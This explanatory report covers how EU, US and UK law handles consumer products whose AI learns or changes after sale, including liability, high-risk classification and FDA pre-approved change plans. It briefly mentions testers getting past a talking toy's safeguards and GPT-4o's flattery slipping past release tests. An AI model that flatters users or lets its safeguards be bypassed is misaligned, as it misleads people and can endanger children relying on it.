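The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a consumer product usually qualifies as high-risk by meeting two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws that the Act lists, or a safety component of one, and that law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

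The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the first condition. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance in matters unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still is. A model that chooses bedroom temperatures probably counts, even if it seems to be a convenience, because a failure could overheat a baby. The filter on a talking toy's answers also counts if its purpose is to prevent harm to the child.

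The second condition excludes most household devices.

| Product | Independent safety assessment before sale? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Electric heater, with or without Wi-Fi | No | No |
| Smart speaker or robot vacuum | No | No |
| Gas room heater with a learning model | Yes | Probably |
| Talking toy | Only if the maker can't rely fully on published standards | Perhaps |
| Chatbot on a phone | No | Usually not |

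Even if the two heaters ran the same model and overheated the same nursery, only the gas one would be high-risk. Its classification is based on the dangers of gas, which are unrelated to what the model learns. The 2026 amendment also clarified that an independent check of a product's use of radio frequencies does not count toward this classification, so adding Wi-Fi does not make a heater high-risk.

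Whether a toy's AI is high-risk can depend on the standards that apply to the toy. Under current toy law, a maker can assess its own toy if harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. Existing standards deal mainly with physical, chemical and electrical hazards. If the safety requirements also cover what a toy says, the maker of a talking bear would need an independent body to assess it, and the bear's AI could then be high-risk.

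Chatbots mainly have to meet transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. But the Act's bans apply to every product, whatever its risk class. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age and distorts their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, even if nobody intended that effect. A toy that got a child to do something dangerous could break this rule.

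Supervision is also split between the EU and national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the same company made both the system and its underlying model. That would cover ChatGPT, but national authorities would normally supervise another company's toy bear that uses OpenAI's model.

### What high-risk status requires after sale

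For the gas heater, the Act adds several duties missing from the general regulation. The system must automatically record events throughout its life, including those that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also actively collect and analyse data on performance in use, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if somebody has died.

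If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, the Act also requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The heater's feedback loop is the same general problem, though it is less certain that a gradually rising temperature counts as a "biased output".

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Unlike the general regulation, the Act requires a new assessment even when the original maker makes the change, unless the change was planned in advance. If another company makes a substantial modification, that company becomes the provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical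 access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply models for high-risk systems must agree in writing on what information and access they will provide. A toymaker with a high-risk toy could use that agreement to require notice before its supplier replaces the model.

None of this binds makers of regulated products yet. The amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, largely because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish as part of guidance by 2 September 2027.

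Older models may stay exempt for much longer. If a maker lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the 2028 date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. What a heater learns in one home hardly counts as a design change, but a new learning rule might. The exemption therefore gives makers a reason to keep old software or to describe their updates as small.

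### Machines and toys

The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must add matching requirements, including logs and monitoring after sale, to the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary household appliances, so it covers a robot lawnmower but not a robot vacuum. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to avoid liability by taking account of the state of science and technology.

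The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already has rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The maker must set limits on the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Under these rules, a lawnmower could learn the shape of a garden but could not learn to keep its blades turning when someone lifts it.

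The regulation also requires records of the safety software versions uploaded after sale to be kept for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be kept for one year. If a law like this covered heaters, an investigator would know which version of the safety software was running on the night of an accident. When machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess the product before sale.

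The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, applies from August 2030. It includes children's mental health in toy safety and will require makers of digital toys to assess risks to it where appropriate. A child's attachment to a talking bear would then fall within the maker's safety assessment, though the maker would still have to find a way to measure it. Bears sold before that date come under the 2009 directive, which predates chatbots in toys.

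### Who pays for the harm

Safety law sets makers' duties, and liability law determines who compensates an injured person. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Claimants must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Software now counts as a product, wherever it runs. A digital service, such as a voice assistant, counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and it is within the maker's control.

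A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's recitals, which explain its aims, add that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

Makers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. That defence no longer works where the cause is software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected service or a substantial modification, provided the cause is within the maker's control. Being able to send updates counts as control, so a company remains liable if it could fix its heaters with an update but chooses not to.

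A heater that learns offline and that nobody can update is a harder case. Its maker could argue that its control over the heater ended at the sale and that the dangerous setting came later. The likely reply is that the defect was the heater's ability to learn a dangerous setting, which it had when it left the factory.

Continued control also raises the standard over time. If the maker can still update a product, the law judges whether it is defective as of when it leaves the maker's control, not the day of sale. A maker that argues that science could not have detected the defect must also answer for what became known at any time while it controlled the product. A better later version does not, by itself, make the older one defective.

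The directive is also the clearest about when a changed product counts as new. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. The recitals explicitly include changes due to continuous learning. Liability normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period. If a heater goes on sale in January 2027 and an update substantially modifies it in January 2033, its maker is liable for it until 2043 instead of 2037.

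Unlike an update, learning has no release date. Somebody would have to decide when the heater's slow climb became substantial, and they couldn't do that without a log. Makers have another reason to keep records. If a claimant presents a plausible case and the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product lacks logging that safety law requires, and that requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

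Several companies may be liable for the same injury, and the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. For a talking bear, they could include the toymaker, the supplier of its AI model and, if the toymaker is outside the EU, the importer. Putting another company's model on the toy's own menu, as FoloToy did for its Kumma bear, looks like consent to that software, but a maker doesn't consent merely by making it technically possible to connect third-party software. Owners can lose part of their compensation if they were also at fault, for example by negligently ignoring an update that would have prevented the harm.

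Harmful speech is the largest uncertainty. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, so a diagnosed illness could count but ordinary loneliness would not. However, it excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice in the Austrian newspaper Krone did not make the printed newspaper defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A toymaker could argue that its bear's answer about matches is like that column. A family could reply that the answer came from the bear's software, which is a product. The family's argument seems stronger, because the newspaper printed what its author wrote, whereas a safer model or filter would have changed what the bear said.

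### A directive four days from its deadline

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction to the text settled that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no visible progress. The German government's bill for a new product liability act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), was among the furthest advanced. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft, but that its government expected to meet the deadline.

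People generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law, so delays matter. The rules will also differ by country. Finland will keep makers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany will mostly exempt them.

Products already on the market when the new EU directive starts to apply stay under the 1985 rules. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will both be in use for about ten years. A heater sold in 2025 might move from the old rules to the new ones if an update substantially modifies it in 2028, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

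Lawmakers had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue over fault in the use of AI. The Commission withdrew it, and in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the parties were split over reviving such rules. Italy has acted alone, and since 30 September people harmed by an AI system there have had access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer.

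### The United States and the United Kingdom

US consumer products generally need no approval before sale. Companies must report hazards to the CPSC, which can seek a recall. The nearest American equivalent to substantial modification applies to children's products, which must pass tests at an independent laboratory. The maker must have them tested again after a "material change" in design, manufacturing or parts that could affect compliance. The rule concerns compliance with existing safety standards, none of which covers conversation, so a toymaker might have to retest a bear after changing its stuffing but probably not after replacing its AI model.

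Injured Americans rely mostly on state law, which usually asks whether a product was defective when it left the seller. That test fits faulty updates badly, though many states also recognise a duty to warn about dangers discovered after sale. Courts are still deciding whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, to proceed if they concerned defects in the app, but not if they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. Families suing over a talking toy would face the same distinction.

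States have begun to regulate AI companions' conversations with users. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. A toy that remembers a child and keeps up a relationship could fall under such laws. A California bill introduced in January 2026 proposed a four-year halt to sales of toys containing companion chatbots.

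The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product rules, including for software in physical products, but does not itself set a test for learning or modification. Great Britain's general safety rules still date from 2005, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

British liability law still gives a maker a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. If an over-the-air update later introduces a defect, that defence could leave an injured person without a strict liability claim. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission consultation, open until 14 January 2027, on treating software and AI as products. The final report is due in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

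### What the numbers in these laws measure

None of these laws sets a numerical limit on how far a product's behaviour may move from the version the maker assessed, and the numbers they do contain are mostly periods of time.

| Law | Number | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | 10 years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear | How long makers answer for a product |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 6 months | Minimum storage of logs |
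| EU Machinery Regulation | 5 years | Trace of safety software versions |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | 24 hours | Reporting a hazard |
| New York and California chatbot laws | 3 hours | Longest gap between reminders |

The three-hour rule comes closest to a limit on conditions of use, but three hours is far too long for the toys tested so far. PIRG's testers got past the Alilo bunny's safeguards in about 20 minutes. The rule also calls only for a reminder, which doesn't end the conversation.

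The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a safe operating envelope. The maker must define limits and prevent the machine from learning to exceed them, but sets the figures through its own risk assessment.

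## Can future changes be approved in advance?

A safety authority can review the limits on a product's future changes before any of them happen. The FDA has the most developed system for this, called the predetermined change control plan. The maker of a medical device describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can release those changes without going back to the agency.

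Without a pre-approved plan for future changes, a maker normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That works for a hip implant but is awkward for a program that its maker retrains every few months. The FDA proposed change plans for AI devices in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law for all kinds of devices in December 2022.

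The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the details. The agency reissued it in August 2025, again as final guidance and with the same three-part plan. The guidance also covers labelling, quality control and the changes that still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). It is not binding, and plans are optional, according to *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an FDA webinar for manufacturers.

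### The three parts of a plan

The FDA does not regulate heaters, but the learning heater shows what each part is for. The figures are invented, and the baseline is the accepted version's rate of four overheated bedrooms per million heater-nights.

| Part | What the maker writes | Example for the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and how the product must perform afterwards | The learning step may be anything from a tenth to a quarter of the gap |
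| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release | Simulate ten million nights, and release only if no more than five per million overheat a bedroom |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the tests reduce the risks | Bigger steps reach a comfortable temperature sooner, and an unsafe one too |

In the protocol, the maker has to keep its test data separate from its training data and commit to pass marks in advance. The FDA also suggests questions for the maker to answer there, such as how it will track injuries by version, whether users can refuse an update, and when it will return devices to an earlier version.

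The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and generally for the same conditions and patients. The agency's hypothetical examples show how strict this is:

- The maker of a hospital alarm plans to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model performs as before, but it can also predict a patient's crisis before it starts. The maker needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan had no test for it.
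- A program helps doctors assess skin lesions, and its plan covers new smartphones whose cameras are good enough. The maker may add such phones, but it may not offer the program directly to patients.
- A program recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining. The maker retrains it but has to use a different method for deciding which answers are correct. The change was in the plan but the test was not, so the maker needs a new application.

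A maker that departs from its plan generally can't sell the device legally, and the FDA may seize devices or seek an injunction.

The 2024 guidance also covers devices that learn in use without anyone checking each change. The FDA considers these devices more complex and suggests that makers set boundaries on what a device may change by itself. It also suggests stating whether all devices will change alike or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. A similar plan for a heater might let each home's night-time settings vary between 16 °C and 24 °C. An assessor could then test the ends of that range instead of every schedule a household might teach the heater.

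Many companies get a new device authorised by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan for future changes, US law requires them to compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. This prevents one form of bio-creep, the build-up of small losses in performance. The changed version becomes the baseline only when the FDA clears it in a later application.

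### The plan for the Apple Watch

Apple has plans for several consumer health features, including one that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. The watch measures the wearer's pulse with a light sensor and produces tachograms, which are short records of the time between beats. One algorithm classifies each tachogram as irregular or not. Another, the confirmation cycle, notifies the wearer only if it finds enough irregular tachograms within a set period.

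In April 2023 Apple asked the FDA to clear a feature identical to the one already on sale, except that it came with a plan for future changes. The FDA cleared it 87 days later. *Tachogram classification algorithm and confirmation cycle algorithm*, published by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the clearance letter and Apple's summary.

| Algorithm | What Apple may change | What must stay the same | Test against the 2023 version |
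|---|---|---|---|
| Tachogram classifier | The threshold for calling a tachogram irregular; the training data, with the same design and number of parameters | Type of sensor signal and output, the confirmation cycle, the intended use | Equivalent sensitivity and specificity |
| Confirmation cycle | How many irregular tachograms trigger a notification, and within what period | Its input and type of output, the classifier, the intended use | Equivalent positive predictive value, the share of notifications that are right |

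Apple has to compare every new version with the 2023 one, so small losses on these measures can't add up from one update to the next. The test data must also include minimum shares of people by age, sex, race and skin tone. Apple trains each version and locks it before release, so the watch does not learn from its wearer under this plan.

The classifier has to pass on both sensitivity and specificity because moving its threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. Figures for another watch feature, which notifies people who may have high blood pressure, illustrate this trade-off. The FDA cleared that feature with a plan in September 2025. According to Apple's summary, published with the clearance letter (FDA, 2025), the feature detected 41.2% of people with high blood pressure and correctly sent no notification to 92.3% of those without it.

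Among 1,000 people, of whom 314 have high blood pressure (the share in Apple's summary), the feature would correctly notify 129 and wrongly notify 53. If an update lowered the threshold so that sensitivity rose to 50% and specificity fell to 85%, the feature would correctly notify 28 more people but also wrongly notify 50 more. A test of sensitivity alone would show the improvement but miss the additional false alarms.

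A plan approved in advance can also keep a modest standard in place. Under a rule like the one for the heartbeat feature, an update that still missed nearly six in ten people with high blood pressure would pass.

FDA records show that Apple's sleep apnoea notifications, cleared in September 2024, have a plan too. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a maker carried out a planned change to Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The developers also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to check that it was no worse for any of them.

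### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Approved plans for future changes are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had them, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Many of these predate the 2022 law, so the share of all devices with plans is probably lower.

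The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will learn of an update. Makers can leave out trade secrets. Apple's summary for the heartbeat feature names every permitted change, but its table doesn't show how much worse a new version may perform than the old one and still count as "equivalent". Those acceptance criteria are in the plan itself. An outsider who tested an update and found that it missed 3% more cases would not know whether it met the criteria.

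Outsiders may also lack a baseline for judging an update. Of the 168 summaries for 2024, only 73 reported the sex of the people in the data, and only 26 reported their race or ethnicity. Someone checking whether an update had made a product worse for women would often not know how many women were in the original test.

### Planned learning under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar but looser rule for high-risk systems, though it will not apply to makers of regulated products until August 2028. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, the first conformity assessment covered them, and the technical documentation describes them.

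*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanation of its aims, describes learning after sale as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. By contrast, a new operating system or software architecture can require a new assessment if it may affect compliance. If a gas heater's original assessment covered settings up to 24 °C, a learned setting of 22 °C would probably not require a new one, but a learned setting of 27 °C would fall outside what was assessed.

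The limits of the exemption are less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines them. CERRE members including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com gave support or input, though the conclusions are Schnurr's own. Companies that update their software often would benefit from a generous exemption.

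Schnurr's example is a program that ranks job applicants. Several changes might or might not count as substantial:

- The employer retrains the program on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off on a settings screen that the vendor provided. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may not.
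- The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the program, and its accuracy changes considerably.

The answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so here too providers have a reason to make it broad.

The same problem arises when a supplier replaces the model in a talking toy. The toy isn't adapting automatically, so the recital's description of learning doesn't fit well. The toymaker could argue that it had planned for the replacement, but nobody could have assessed the new model before it existed.

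Even an approved change can cause problems in other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive estimates unlike those they were tested on, so the ward alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it.

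The same could happen at home. Suppose a nursery heater relies on a separate thermometer that always reads 1 °C too high. To stop heating when the room is really at 24 °C, the heater's maker sets it to switch off at a reading of 25 °C. If the thermometer's maker then corrects the error in an update, the heater will let the nursery reach 25 °C, even though neither company has broken its own plan.

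Of the problems Schnurr raises, the most difficult for toys and chatbots is that general-purpose systems have no assessed baseline. The test for a substantial modification compares a system with the version that went through a conformity assessment, and a general chatbot has usually not had one. The many household AI products that are not high-risk have no such baseline under the Act either.

Schnurr also discusses trials on real users. If a company sends an updated version of a high-risk system to a few customers, a regulator might treat that as research or as the release of a modified system. If it counts as a release, the company may need a new assessment before the trial, even though the trial was meant to help show whether the update was safe.

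Schnurr wants guidelines with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and numerical limits where feasible. The paper suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check on the combined effect of small updates, but warns about the cost to companies. As of June 2026, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but not its promised guidance on substantial modification.

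### Certifying the product again

The alternative to approving changes in advance is to reassess the product after it changes or at regular intervals. Two recent documents for consumer products partly adopt this approach, but neither creates a full system of repeated approval.

The testing company UL Solutions (2025) announced a service that certifies AI products against UL 3115, which it had published on 31 October that year. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a set of safety criteria that the company writes for new technology before an established standard exists. Testers assess a product's robustness, reliability, transparency and security, among other things, and a product that passes may carry the UL Mark. One reason the company gave for the service was the growing number of products that learn by themselves or change through wireless updates. It offers services for products in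 development and in operation, but it didn't specify in the announcement how much a product may change before it needs a new assessment.

Certifiers traditionally follow up with factory inspections, but every heater in the factory still has its original settings. To certify a heater that has been learning for a year, the inspector would need a used one or a copy of its learned settings.

The standards organisation ASTM International has revised F3463, its guide to the safety of internet-connected consumer products, to cover AI. In *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard*, committee member Travis Norton recommends a safety assessment before sale and "ongoing evaluation" afterwards, partly because AI products can continue to learn. ASTM also expects makers, importers and retailers to test software and collect data on incidents. Regulators can use the guide when they investigate incidents,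 or promote it where no specific rules exist. Because it is only a guide, companies can choose how thoroughly to follow it.

### Plans or repeated approval?

Repeated approval is slow. Apple waited 87 days for the review of a plan attached to an otherwise unchanged feature. If a heater's maker released an update every month and each needed a review of that length, two newer versions would be waiting by the time the first was approved, and a third would be almost due.

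Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. In the earlier example, a faulty update raised the number of fires from two a year to twenty. If the repair had to wait 87 days for approval, about four more homes would burn than if the maker had sent it at once. A sensible rule would let makers return to an approved version immediately and send other urgent repairs before they are reviewed.

A plan avoids most of this waiting, but it covers only changes that somebody foresaw. A toymaker could write a plan for replacing the toy's model, with a fixed test suite and pass marks. Those tests could still miss a new fault, as OpenAI's release tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. The FDA handles an unforeseen ability through a new application, but the maker has to notice the ability first. The maker of the imaginary hospital alarm had a good reason to notice that its model could predict a crisis, because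 it could advertise that. A toymaker has much less reason to look for new ways its bear might upset a child.

A plan also can't cover changes in the home, such as a baby moving into the room with the heater. Periodic recertification could catch some of those changes, but only if the assessors examined used products and asked how people were using them.

| Change | Can a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
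| The maker adjusts the heater's learning step | Yes | It is one number, and testers can try its whole range |
| The heater learns a schedule between 16 °C and 24 °C | Yes | The limits fix the worst case |
| The maker starts selling the heater for nurseries | No | The people at risk are different, so the first assessment no longer fits |
| The toymaker retrains the filter on a toy's answers | Mostly | A fixed test suite can compare the versions, with fresh questions for new slang |
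| The supplier replaces the toy's model | Partly | Tests can check for known faults, but the new model may have others |

The plan seems better suited to changes in the "yes" rows, and a fresh assessment to the rest. If ten of a maker's twelve updates in a year fell within its plan, the maker would need two reviews instead of twelve.

Someone would still have to authorise the plan. The CPSC has no pre-sale review in which it could do so. A certifier such as UL Solutions could approve the plan as part of certification, but its only sanction is to withdraw its mark, while the FDA can go to court. In the EU, the makers of most household devices would in effect approve their own plans.
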